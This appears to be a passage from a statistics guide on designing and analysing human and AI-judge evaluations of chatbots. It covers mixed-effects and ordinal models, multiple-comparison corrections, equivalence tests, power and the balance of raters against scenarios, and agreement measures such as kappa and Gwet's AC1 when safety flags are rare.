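The average μ and the lead β are fixed effects, meaning single numbers that the team wants to know. The others are random effects. The model treats the scenarios and raters as samples from larger groups and estimates how much each group varies. Howcroft and Rieser write a model of this kind in the notation of the statistics program R:

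`rating ~ system + (system|participant) + (system|item)`

The first bracket contains each rater's strictness and preference. The second contains each scenario's difficulty and the degree to which it suits one chatbot.

Leaving out a term can repeat the earlier mistake. Without the conversation term, the model would treat three scores for the same conversation as independent after accounting for the scenario's general difficulty, and the standard error would again be about 0.075 instead of 0.09.

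The preference term has an even larger effect. The t-test with a standard error of 0.09 accounts for variation between scenarios but not between raters. Suppose A's true lead varies across the raters the team could have hired, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. With three raters, this variation adds a standard error of 0.15/√3 = 0.087. The total standard error becomes √(0.09² + 0.087²), or about 0.125, and A's lead is no longer significant. Adding more scenarios would not reduce the error from the choice of raters.

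Three raters are also too few to estimate how much preferences vary, and the software may report zero variation only because there are so few raters. A team with three raters could publish A's lead for each of them separately and state that its test applies only to these three people. To draw a conclusion about raters in general, it has to recruit more.

### The ordinal version

An ordinal mixed-effects model has the same terms but does not assume equal steps. It assumes that each rater has a continuous impression of the conversation, which the scale cuts into five ranges. Four thresholds, τ₁ to τ₄, mark the cuts. The probability of a score of k or lower is

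P(score ≤ k) = Φ(τₖ − m),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and m is the sum β·x + scenario + conversation + rater + preference·x. The bell curve takes over the role of the error. Because the model estimates the thresholds from the data, the range for a 4 can be much wider than the range for a 2.

To see how this works, we can leave aside the differences between scenarios and raters and measure A's impressions from B's level. Suppose B's scores are distributed as in the second row of the table. Five per cent of them are ones, and 5% of a bell curve lies below −1.64, so that is the first threshold. Fifteen per cent are ones or twos, which puts the second threshold at −1.04. The other two are at −0.25 and 0.84. If A's conversations make an impression that is 0.2 units better, the bell curve moves to the right while the thresholds stay where they are:

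| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot B | 5% | 10% | 25% | 40% | 20% | 3.60 |
| Chatbot A | 3% | 8% | 22% | 41% | 26% | 3.79 |

Software works in reverse, starting with the scores and finding the thresholds and shift that make them most probable. The shift is harder to interpret than a difference in points, so it helps to convert it back into shares like these.

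The ordinal model has its own assumptions, including the bell curve, which *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables* (2020) objects to in a related field, factor analysis. The standard version also assumes that A's advantage shifts the whole curve by the same amount, so it would poorly describe a chatbot that is often brilliant but sometimes terrible.

#### How much does the ordinal model gain?

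Howcroft and Rieser compared the two kinds of mixed-effects model in a simulation. They first fitted ordinal models to six sets of human ratings of generated text to estimate how much scenarios and raters typically vary. They then simulated studies of two systems, with 50, 100 or 500 items per system, 3 or 10 raters per item, and 25 items per rater. The true difference between the systems ranged from a quarter of the distance between neighbouring thresholds to the full distance. For each combination of settings, they ran 100 simulated studies and counted how often the difference was significant at the 5% level under each model.

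The ordinal model detected a real difference between systems more often in every setting. With 50 items, it was about as powerful as the ordinary model with 100. The advantage was greatest for small differences and for ratings that varied a lot, and it nearly disappeared when ratings varied very little. In the real data, nine of 12 estimated differences between systems were smaller than three quarters of the distance between thresholds. A study with 100 items and three ratings per item needed the ordinal model to detect a difference of that size with 80% power, unless the variation was low.

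There are reasons to expect the ordinal model to reduce the number of conversations needed by less than half. The simulated scores came from an ordinal model, so the analysis matched the data exactly. *Power Properties of Ordinal Regression Models for Likert Type Data* reports the same advantage in another simulation and calls it unsurprising for this reason. In that study, the t-test also found more differences than the Wilcoxon test. The two systems that Howcroft and Rieser simulated always differed, so their results don't show how often the ordinal model finds a difference where none exists. They adjusted the p-values for small samples only in the ordinary model, which may explain part of the gap. With 100 runs per setting, a power of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

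The ordinal model is still a good choice for single five-point scores, especially if many are at one end of the scale. A team that prefers the t-test because readers understand it can run the ordinal model as a check. If the two lead to different conclusions, the result depends on assumptions about the scale, and the team should report this.

### Testing many dimensions at once

When two chatbots are equal, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If a team runs independent tests on eight dimensions where the chatbots are equal, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. The team might then report that one chatbot is significantly warmer when the difference arose by chance. Comparing many chatbots has the same effect. Ten chatbots form 45 pairs, so if all ten were equal, testing every pair would give more than two false alarms on average.

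The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With eight tests, p has to be below 0.05/8 = 0.00625. The Holm correction gives the same protection but misses fewer real differences. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, then 0.05/6 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its limit. Suppose the two-chatbot study had eight dimensions, including coherence, and these were the five smallest p-values:

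| Dimension | p-value | Limit | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.004 | 0.05/8 = 0.0063 | Yes |
| Relevance | 0.007 | 0.05/7 = 0.0071 | Yes |
| Engagingness | 0.012 | 0.05/6 = 0.0083 | No, so the procedure stops |
| Coherence | 0.03 | – | No |
| Informativeness | 0.04 | – | No |

Without a correction, all five dimensions would be significant. Two remain significant under the Holm correction, but only one does under Bonferroni, because the other's p-value of 0.007 is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00625. A's lead in coherence was significant when it was the only result, but it no longer is.

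Scores on different dimensions usually rise and fall together, so the tests are not independent and the chance of a false alarm is below 34%. The Holm correction is still valid, but it is stricter than necessary. Teams that are only looking for promising differences to study further can use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. Under this procedure, the differences on three of the five dimensions in the table would count as significant.

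Corrections for multiple tests only help if the team counts every test it ran, including unpublished ones. It is often better to name one main dimension before collecting ratings, test that one at the 5% level, and present the others as exploratory.

### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

Suppose the team had used only 20 scenarios and found the same lead of 0.20 with the same standard deviation of 0.9. The standard error would be 0.20 and the p-value 0.33. The 95% interval would run from −0.22 to 0.62, so A could be slightly worse than B or much better. The study would be too small to tell which, and its result would not show that the chatbots are equally coherent. The next section, on power, covers how many scenarios a study needs.

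A similar mistake is to conclude that one chatbot is better than another because only the first has a significant lead over a third. Suppose A leads an older chatbot, C, by 0.20 points and B leads C by 0.15, both with a standard error of 0.09. A's lead is significant and B's, with a p-value of 0.10, is not, but this does not show that A is better than B. They are only 0.05 points apart, and the team has to test that difference directly.

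To show that two chatbots are similar, the team needs an equivalence test. It first chooses a margin, the largest difference that it would consider unimportant. Suppose it chooses 0.3 points, which is how far a chatbot's average rating would fall if three in ten of its conversations were rated one point lower. The team then usually runs two one-sided tests, one for whether A's lead is above −0.3 and one for whether it is below 0.3. If both are significant at the 5% level, the chatbots are equivalent within the margin.

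For example, if A leads by 0.05 points over 100 scenarios with a standard error of 0.09, the lead is (0.05 + 0.3)/0.09 = 3.9 standard errors above the lower limit and (0.3 − 0.05)/0.09 = 2.8 below the upper one. The larger of the two p-values is about 0.003, so the team can conclude that the chatbots are equivalent. It can also conclude this from the 90% confidence interval, −0.10 to 0.20, which lies entirely within the margin.

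With the original lead of 0.20, the 90% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.35 and extends beyond the margin, so the team could not claim equivalence. If the margin were 0.4, the team could claim equivalence, and A would be both significantly better than B and equivalent to it. Both results can hold because there probably is a difference, but it is smaller than the team considers important.

The margin therefore largely decides the result, so the team has to justify and record it before collecting ratings. If B is a cheaper replacement for A, the team may only need to show that B is not much worse. It can do this with one of the two tests, called a non-inferiority test, which sets no limit on how much better B can be.

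## How many conversations and how many raters are needed?

The power of a study is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. Suppose A's true lead in coherence, over all the scenarios the team could have written, is 0.20 points. One study of 100 scenarios might measure a lead of 0.10 and another a lead of 0.30. With a standard error of 0.09, only leads above about 0.18 are significant. About 60% of such studies would measure a lead that large, so the power is 60%. The other 40% would miss the real difference by chance, even if they were run correctly.

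The size of the difference is the effect size, which researchers give in points or, as with Cohen's d, in standard deviations. By convention, a study should have at least 80% power for the smallest difference that matters to the team. The difference then has to be about 2.8 standard errors, because significance takes 1.96 and clearing that limit four times out of five takes another 0.84. This gives the number of scenarios:

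N = (2.8 × standard deviation / difference)².

If the standard deviation is 0.9, detecting a difference of 0.20 requires about 160 scenarios. Detecting a difference of 0.10 requires about 635, because halving the difference quadruples the number of scenarios needed.

When power is low, the leads that reach significance are also too large on average. If A's true lead were 0.10 points, about 19% of studies with 100 scenarios would find a significant lead for A. Those studies would report an average lead of 0.23 points, more than twice the true one, because smaller leads would not have been significant.

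Statistical power depends on the question being tested. Müller and colleagues calculated that 200 dialogues with five raters each gave them 80% power to detect an ICC as low as 0.06. That is enough to establish that raters agree at all, but readers can't work out from it how small a difference between two chatbots the same ratings could detect.

### Too few ratings in 2019

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) surveyed human evaluations from EMNLP 2019, a large conference on language technology. They collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers in which raters scored a new model and the best older one on Likert scales. Of these, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and 57% collected three ratings per item. Only 24% of the human evaluations in the wider survey reported a significance test.

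Card and colleagues estimated from several large datasets how much ratings typically vary, then simulated experiments with the same variation to find out what such studies could detect. The most common design, with three raters and 100 items, had less than 80% power unless the models differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Even with unusually consistent ratings, the design was too small to detect a difference of 0.05, which corresponds to A's lead of 0.20 on the five-point scale.

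The problem has probably become harder since that survey, whose models are long obsolete. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) points out that good models may differ less often or more subtly, so it takes more ratings to tell them apart. Power calculations have become easier since Card and colleagues published their code, but studies can still have too little power. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of legal texts, used that code and reported a power of 0.33 for comparing its two best automatic measures.

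### More scenarios or more ratings of each?

A team that can pay for a fixed number of ratings has to decide how to spread them. In the two-chatbot study, the 300 differences between a rater's scores for A and B had a standard deviation of 1.3, so their variance was 1.69. Suppose 0.37 of this variance comes from the scenarios, because A does better in some and B in others, and 1.32 is rating noise. With N scenarios and K raters for each, the standard error of A's lead is

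√(0.37/N + 1.32/(N × K)).

The team could have collected the same 300 pairs of scores in other ways:

| Design | Standard error | Power for a true lead of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 scenarios, each rated once | 0.075 | 76% |
| 100 scenarios, each rated three times | 0.090 | 60% |
| 30 scenarios, each rated ten times | 0.129 | 32% |

The rating noise contributes 1.32/300 in every row, while the contribution of the scenarios shrinks as their number grows. A rating of a new scenario reduces both sources of error, but an extra rating of an old one reduces only the contribution of the rating noise.

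New scenarios also cost money, though. The cheapest design for a given standard error has

K = √(1.32/0.37 × cost of a scenario / cost of a pair of ratings).

If a simulated user produces both conversations for a few cents, the result is below 1, so the team should have each scenario rated once. If live participants hold the conversations, at five times the cost of having one rater read them, the result is 4.2. Single ratings also provide no measure of agreement, but the team can get one by having three people rate a random subset of perhaps 50 scenarios.

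### When raters favour different chatbots

This formula leaves out individual raters' preferences for A or B, which the mixed-effects model includes. Suppose these preferences have a variance of 0.06, or a standard deviation of about 0.24 points instead of the 0.15 assumed earlier. Including them adds a third term under the square root, 0.06 divided by the total number of raters.

With three raters in all, the extra term is 0.02, more than twice the 0.0081 from the other two sources together. The standard error for 100 scenarios rises from 0.09 to about 0.17, and a lead of 0.20 is no longer significant. The table shows what the team could do about it:

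| Scenarios | Ratings per conversation | Raters in the whole study | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3 | 0.168 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3 | 0.144 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 3 | 0.142 |
| 100 | 3 | 30 | 0.100 |
| 300 | 1 | 30 | 0.087 |

Using a hundred times as many scenarios barely reduces the error, which cannot fall below √(0.06/3), or 0.141, with three raters. Spreading the original 300 pairs of ratings over 30 people reduces the error by 40% and costs hardly more, apart from training them. With fewer than 12 raters, the team could not reach 80% power to detect a lead of 0.20, however many scenarios it used. K, the number of ratings per conversation, is therefore a poor guide to the size of a study unless the paper also gives the total number of raters.

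Preferences of this kind explain much of what Card and colleagues found. In their typical setting, the standard deviation on the 0-to-1 scale was 0.11 for raters' preferences, 0.14 for differences between items and 0.26 for noise. With three raters and 100 items, the variance of the average difference is 0.11²/3 + 0.14²/100 + 2 × 0.26²/300, or about 0.0047, and raters' preferences account for 86% of it. But the simulations assumed that the same three people rated every item, and a study that spread three ratings per item across 30 crowdworkers would have had considerably more power.

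Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, found the same problem in their data. Three fluent Bangla speakers had rated how well eight language models expressed the emotion of 290 sentences in emojis, which gave 6,960 ratings. The usual paired test found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the raters as a sample from a larger population, none of the 28 differences was significant. Leaving out each rater in turn changed the winner in two of three cases, and one model moved between first and last place.

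They calculated that a reliability of 0.8 would take 27 raters, and that three raters could not reach it with any number of sentences. The figure of 27 is probably too low, because they seem to have treated the observed spread of the eight models' averages as real, although conflicting preferences alone could easily have produced it. The case is also extreme, because the raters hardly agreed (ordinal alpha was 0.014). Since a test with three raters misses most real differences, the result doesn't show that the eight models are equally good.

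#### An AI judge is one rater

AI judges make it easy to score thousands of conversations, but scoring more conversations does not average out a judge's preferences either. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) analysed 350,000 scores that nine judges gave to the answers of several dozen systems. On questions from MT-Bench, a popular test for chatbots, the reliability of a single judge could not exceed 0.60, however many questions there were. When Anand kept only the six judges that a team would plausibly use today, the limit was 0.80.

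The format mattered more than the number of judges. When judges chose between two answers instead of scoring each one, the limit rose to 0.986, so they disagreed much less about which systems were better. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so each pair has to appear in both orders. The benefit of side-by-side choices may not extend to human raters. When Finch and colleagues compared groups of raters, they found that raters' preferences mattered more in side-by-side choices.

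### One rating per item or forty?

Published advice on K, the number of ratings per item, ranges from one to a hundred. These recommendations conflict less than they seem to because they come from studies of different questions.

The best evidence for single ratings comes from machine translation. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) had professional translators mark the errors in translations of 181 documents, by 15 systems for German and 13 for Chinese. Three people marked every translation. The team simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, then checked how often two of them agreed. Two studies counted as agreeing only if every significant difference in the first pointed the same way in the second.

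For the same total number of ratings, rating each translation once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. Which rater got which translation mattered even more. When the same person rated all systems' translations of a document, the rankings for German were about twice as stable as when any rater could be given any translation. This strongly supports giving both conversations on a scenario to the same rater.

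Riley and colleagues caution that their raters were experts who knew the task well, and that no translation had more than three ratings. All the simulated studies also drew on the same seven raters for German and the same six for Chinese. If these raters shared preferences, the rankings would look stable even though a new group of translators might rank the systems differently.

#### Matching the spread of opinion

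The case for many ratings per item comes from one research group's simulations of a different kind of comparison. People and systems answer the same question, such as how toxic a comment is, and the better system is the one whose answers are closer to people's, so people don't score the systems themselves.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted a simulator to real datasets and generated answers from a large pool of people and two systems. One system answered exactly as people did, and the other was slightly off. The researchers varied the number of items and the number of answers per item, and checked when a significance test could tell the systems apart. For many measures, 5 to 10 answers per item were too few. With 1,000 items, at least 25 answers per item were needed when they measured each system's error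 as the average distance between its mean answer and people's mean answer on an item. When they only counted the items on which each system came closer to people's answers, adding items helped more than adding answers per item.

Measuring the distance between predicted and observed shares requires many ratings per item, because distances cannot be negative and so errors on different items don't cancel out. Suppose 30% of people would call each of a thousand comments toxic. One filter correctly predicts 30% every time, and another predicts 20%. If one person rates each comment, the observed share is either 0% or 100%. The correct filter is then off by 0.3 on 70% of the comments and by 0.7 on the rest, or 0.42 on average, while the other filter is off by 0.38. The worse filter scores better, and using a million comments would not change that. With three people per comment, the average distance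 is 0.21 for the correct filter and 0.24 for the other, so the correct filter scores better.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the simulations to answers in categories, with budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings. One of their datasets was DICES, in which 123 people judged the safety of each of 350 chatbot conversations. There, the best design depended on the measure:

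- For accuracy, the share of items on which a system's most common answer matches people's most common answer, the smallest sufficient budget was 1,000 ratings, with one per item.
- For the distance between the full distributions of answers, 500 ratings were enough, with 80 per item.

The second design has only about six conversations. That works in a simulator, where every item comes from the same simple distribution, but six real conversations could not cover the situations in which people use a chatbot. The simulators also draw K answers from each system, so part of the benefit of a larger K comes from having more samples of each system's behaviour.

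#### Following raters from item to item

Both simulations treated every rating as coming from a new person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) dropped this assumption. They drew conversations and raters at random from the real DICES data and kept each rater's answers to all the chosen conversations together, so a rater who flagged nearly everything did so throughout. They made the worse system by changing 30% of its answers at random, a large difference. Accuracy then required 5,000 ratings, with 40 people judging each of 125 conversations. When they changed only 20% of the answers, even 50,000 ratings were not enough.

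This is five times the earlier budget for the same dataset, but following the raters explains only part of the increase. When Pandita and colleagues drew new raters for each conversation, accuracy still required 5,000 ratings at 40 per item, though the p-value at that budget fell from 0.045 to 0.019. The rest of the increase presumably comes from using real ratings instead of an assumed distribution. Following raters made a clearer difference for the smaller gap between systems, where 25,000 ratings were enough without it, and in a dataset of toxic comments, where it raised the budget for accuracy from 500 to 2,500. All these budgets bring the estimated p-value just below 0.05, which is probably a weaker requirement than 80% power.

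*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) summarises this research for a wider audience and concludes that one to five raters per item are often too few. This conclusion applies when researchers want to know how opinions vary on each item, for instance if the team in the two-chatbot study wants to know what share of people would find the painkiller advice unsafe. But if the team wants to estimate A's average lead in coherence, adding a second rating of the same conversation helps less than adding a new scenario, provided that enough different people take part.

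### From a pilot to a fixed design

No table can give the right N and K for a new study, because they depend on variances that differ between tasks. The team can estimate these variances first:

1. **Choose the smallest difference that matters.** This is a decision about users and costs. The team should not copy the lead it finds in the pilot, which is too uncertain to plan with.
2. **Run a pilot in which everyone rates everything.** Six raters and 20 scenarios, for example, make 240 coherence scores. If each rater saw different scenarios only once, the team could not tell a rater's preference from an unusual scenario.
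3. **Estimate the variances.** A mixed-effects model separates the scenarios, the raters' preferences and the noise. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, a tutorial, explains how to convert them into shares of the total and enter these into a free online calculator.
4. **Simulate the planned study.** The method of Card and colleagues is to generate artificial scores with the chosen difference and the estimated variances, run the planned test, and repeat this many times. The power is the share of runs with a significant result in the right direction. With 1,000 runs, an estimate of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points.
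5. **Fix the number of scenarios, the ratings per conversation and the total number of raters.** The team records all three before the main study begins.

The estimate for raters' preferences is the weakest part of this plan because, with six raters, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. The team should therefore also simulate a pessimistic value. For AI judges, a larger pilot costs little. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends varying everything that may vary in use, such as the wording of the judge's prompt, and using the results to calculate how precise a larger design would be.

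With the variances in the example and 30 raters, detecting a difference of 0.20 with 80% power requires about 550 scenarios, each rated once, or about 18 per rater. If only differences of at least 0.30 matter, about 180 scenarios are enough. These numbers are for coherence scores, and measuring rare safety harms can require far more conversations.

Adding a few more scenarios and testing again when a result narrowly misses significance makes a false alarm more likely. If two chatbots are equally good, a team that tests after each of five equal batches of scenarios and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has a 14% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%. A team that wants to test early has to plan for it and use a stricter threshold at each test.

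## What can be concluded when raters flag almost nothing as unsafe?

Raters find nothing to flag in most ordinary chatbot conversations, which makes a safety study hard to interpret. Raters can agree on 98% of conversations and still have a kappa near zero, and a handful of unsafe conversations is too few to estimate a rate precisely or to show that one chatbot is safer than another.

Suppose the three raters in the two-chatbot study check A's 100 conversations for safety, and 97 get no flag. The other three conversations could produce either row of this table:

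| Result | Conversations with one flag | Conversations with two flags | Percentage agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters flag the same conversation | 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.24 |
| No two raters flag the same conversation | 3 | 0 | 98% | −0.01 |

Agreement is 98% in both rows because all three pairs of raters agree on 97 conversations and only one pair agrees on each of the other three, which gives (97 + 3 × 1/3)/100. The two results differ by a single answer out of 300.

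### Why kappa falls when flags are rare

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, point out that kappa is often easier to understand in terms of disagreement:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

When two raters flag the same conversation, there are four flags in all, or 1.33% of the 300 answers. Two answers drawn at random would differ 2.63% of the time (2 × 0.0133 × 0.9867). The raters disagreed 2% of the time, so kappa is 1 − 2/2.63 = 0.24. If half of the answers had been flags, random answers would have differed 50% of the time, and the same 2% disagreement would have given a kappa of 1 − 2/50 = 0.96.

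With three separate flags, the expected disagreement is 1.98%. The raters disagreed slightly more often than that, so kappa is just below zero. If nobody flags anything, the observed and expected disagreement are both zero, so kappa cannot be calculated.

A kappa computed from so few flags is also very uncertain. About 37% of bootstrap samples omit the conversation with two flags, and their kappa is negative or undefined. If one more rater had flagged one of the other two disputed conversations, kappa would have been 0.39 instead of 0.24.

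### A defect of kappa or a correct warning?

The physician Alvan Feinstein and the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti drew attention to this problem in 1990, and statisticians have argued about it ever since. Critics of kappa think a measure of agreement should not be low when raters nearly always agree. According to *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ*, doctors and researchers have long been unhappy with kappa for this reason.

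Quarfoot and Levine illustrate the objection with invented teams of three raters who estimate how experienced seven pilots are. One team agrees on six of the seven pilots and gives almost all the same scores, yet its kappa is slightly negative. Another team disagrees on all seven but uses more of the scale, and it has the highest kappa. Quarfoot and Levine want a measure that gives roughly the same value for the same level of agreement, however the scores are distributed.

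Vanbelle and colleagues defend kappa by distinguishing agreement from reliability, which they define as the ability to tell the rated cases apart. When nearly all the cases are alike, they are hard to tell apart, and a small amount of error matters more. On this view, a low kappa is a valid sign that the data do not show whether the raters can recognise an unsafe conversation.

A simple model shows what each side has right. Suppose each rater catches 90% of unsafe conversations and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, with independent errors. The raters' skill stays the same in every row of the table, and only the share of unsafe conversations changes:

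| Truly unsafe conversations | Percentage agreement | Kappa | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 99% |
| 1% | 98% | 0.42 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 0.07 | 8% |

When safe conversations vastly outnumber unsafe ones, even a small rate of false alarms produces more wrong flags than right ones. A low kappa reflects this problem, so in a safety study it is a useful warning about the flags. Kappa's critics are right, though, that a low value does not prove the raters are careless or badly trained.

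### Negative alpha for the clearest result

A low value can accompany even a study's clearest finding. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 language models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated month. The fictional user starts out stressed and worried about online privacy, and ends up believing that algorithms control nearly everyone and that the chatbot is an ally.

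Four trained psychology students rated all 449 replies on how well the model recognised the user's condition. A reply scored 1 if it treated the user's claims as ordinary questions about technology, and 4 if it consistently treated them as signs of a mental health problem. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 across all replies, but ranged from below zero to 0.84 for individual models.

Alpha was negative only for Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the four models on which the raters agreed most. These models never got beyond the lowest stage in 30 days, so the raters had almost no variation to detect. If the students gave such a model 117 ones and three twos, with each two on a different day, they would agree 95% of the time, but alpha would be −0.02. Discarding models with a low alpha would have removed the study's most worrying result.

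Alpha was also low (0.17) for another question in the study, but for a different reason. The students had to flag replies that told the user both to stop talking to the chatbot and to see a professional. One student flagged 6% of replies and another flagged 38%, a gap that rare flags cannot explain. Sterna and colleagues concluded that the students had interpreted the question inconsistently, and that some had confused advice to seek treatment with advice to leave the chatbot.

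Comparing the raters' individual flag rates is therefore a good first step in investigating a low kappa or alpha. Similar, very low rates suggest that few conversations were unsafe, although the raters may also be flagging different conversations. Very different rates suggest that the raters disagree about what counts as unsafe. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend publishing each rater's rate.

### Gwet's AC1

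The best-known alternative to kappa for rare categories is AC1, from Gwet (2008), *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For a yes-or-no question, the estimate is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that are flags. It is at most 0.5 and approaches zero as flags become rare.

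With four flags in 300 answers, Gwet's chance agreement is 0.026, so AC1 is (0.98 − 0.026)/(1 − 0.026) = 0.98, while kappa is 0.24.

Vanbelle and colleagues mention the criticism that AC1 subtracts an expected disagreement from an observed agreement, because 2p(1 − p) is the probability that two random answers differ. When flags are rare, 2p(1 − p) is close to zero, so AC1 is close to the percentage agreement.

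AC1 therefore has the same limitations as percentage agreement. It is 0.98 whether two raters flag the same conversation or all three flag different ones. Three raters who each flagged 1% of conversations at random would also have an AC1 of about 0.98. In the model where raters' skill stays constant, AC1 rises from 0.80 to 0.98 as unsafe conversations become rarer, while the share of flags that are correct falls from 99% to 8%.

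The Brennan-Prediger coefficient, which Quarfoot and Levine recommend along with a version of Gwet's measure for ordered scales, has a similar weakness. For yes-or-no questions, it sets chance agreement at 50%, so 98% agreement always gives a coefficient of 0.96.

Switching from kappa to AC1 can make agreement on the same ratings look much higher. *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* reports both measures for three raters and 1,170 decisions. Fleiss' kappa was 0.61, which is "substantial" agreement in the Landis and Koch bands, and AC1 was 0.89, which is "almost perfect". But Landis and Koch wrote these bands for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that they are inappropriate for AC1.

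#### An AC1 that does not match its formula

Reported AC1 values can also be wrong. *StagePilot* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that simulates conversations between an online predator and a teenager, to teach young people to recognise grooming. Six people judged whether 30 excerpts could plausibly have been written by a human, apparently working in pairs with ten excerpts per pair. In two of the three pairs, all or nearly all the answers were yes, which creates the same statistical problem as a safety question with almost no flags.

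The table compares the published AC1 values with the results of Gwet's formula:

| Pair | Share of excerpts judged humanlike | Agreement | Published AC1 | AC1 from Gwet's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100% and 100% | 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| C and D | 0% and 100% | 0% | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| E and F | 100% and 90% | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |

Scott's pi would give −0.05 for E and F, so An and colleagues may have calculated that measure instead. For A and B, Scott's pi is undefined, and some software may print zero in such cases. Readers can spot errors like these because the study also gives the percentage agreement and each person's share of yes answers. Those shares also show that C judged none of the excerpts humanlike while D judged all of them humanlike, a disagreement that can't be seen in the overall figure of 81.6% humanlike excerpts.

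### Agreement on the flags alone

A more direct and commonly used measure is positive agreement, the chance that a second rater, picked at random, also flagged a conversation that one rater flagged. *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) treats agreement on one category as a specific question that a summary such as kappa cannot answer.

In the example with four flags, two are on conversations that no other rater flagged, so each scores 0. The other two are on the same conversation. For each of these, one of the other two raters agrees, so each scores ½. Positive agreement is the average, (0 + 0 + ½ + ½)/4 = 0.25. A second rater chosen at random therefore agrees with a flag one time in four, while agreement on "safe" answers is 99%. If no two raters flag the same conversation, positive agreement is zero.

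Positive agreement also helps to explain kappa. For yes-or-no questions that all raters answer,

Fleiss' kappa = (positive agreement − share of flags) / (1 − share of flags).

In the example, Fleiss' kappa is (0.25 − 0.013)/(1 − 0.013) = 0.24, close to the positive agreement of 0.25. The two are nearly the same whenever flags are rare. Kappa can therefore be 0.24 even with 98% agreement, because it roughly measures the share of flags that a second rater supports.

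Positive agreement does not correct for chance, so raters who flagged half of all conversations at random would reach 0.5. Raters who flag often also influence it more, because they contribute more flags. Readers cannot tell from a value of 0.25 whether it is based on four flags or four hundred.

None of these measures can detect a danger that every rater missed. The team can at least publish how many conversations received zero, one, two and three flags, so that readers can calculate percentage agreement, Fleiss' kappa, AC1 and positive agreement.

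### Which conversations count as unsafe?

The team has to turn the raters' flags into one decision per conversation before it can report a rate. It can count a conversation as unsafe if any rater flags it, if a majority do, or if an adjudicator, usually an expert, confirms a flag. With four flags in the example, the any-flag rule gives an unsafe rate of 3% and the majority rule gives 1%.

The better rule depends on why raters disagree. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are unsafe, each of three raters wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, their errors are independent, and the adjudicator is always right. The table compares the rules when the danger is obvious and each rater catches it 90% of the time, and when it is subtle and each catches it 40% of the time.

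| Rule | Obvious dangers found, of 100 | Subtle dangers found, of 100 | Safe conversations counted as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater only | 90 | 40 | 99 |
| Any of three raters | 100 | 78 | 294 |
| Majority of three | 97 | 35 | 3 |
| Any flag, then adjudication | 100 | 78 | 0 |

The majority rule removes nearly all the false alarms and misses few obvious dangers, but it misses more subtle dangers than a single rater would, because two people have to notice the same problem. In the headache scenario, it would miss the danger if only one rater knew that the dose was unsafe.

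The any-flag rule finds more of the subtle dangers, but three-quarters of the conversations it counts as unsafe are harmless, even when the dangers are obvious. Its result also depends on the number of raters. With ten raters instead of three, the share of safe conversations that get at least one false flag rises from 3% to almost 10%, so studies that use this rule with different numbers of raters can't be compared directly.

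Adjudication combines the advantages of the other rules, but it requires reading a few hundred conversations twice, and adjudicators make mistakes. After the confusion about the flag in the delusions study, one adjudicator re-coded all the flagged replies with clearer definitions, and a second coder checked 43 of them. Their kappa was 0.90 for advice to limit or stop using the chatbot and 0.68 for advice to seek professional help. The second coder was stricter in all nine disagreements, so the published counts may be slightly too high.

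An adjudicator who reads only flagged conversations will also miss any dangers that nobody flagged. The team should therefore include a random sample of unflagged conversations, without revealing to the adjudicator which were flagged. It should choose its rule before collecting ratings and also publish the rates under the other rules.

### No unsafe conversations in 100

Suppose raters flag none of A's 100 conversations. The true unsafe rate could still be above zero. If 3% of A's conversations were unsafe, the chance of drawing 100 safe ones would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. By convention, researchers treat 3% as the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence.

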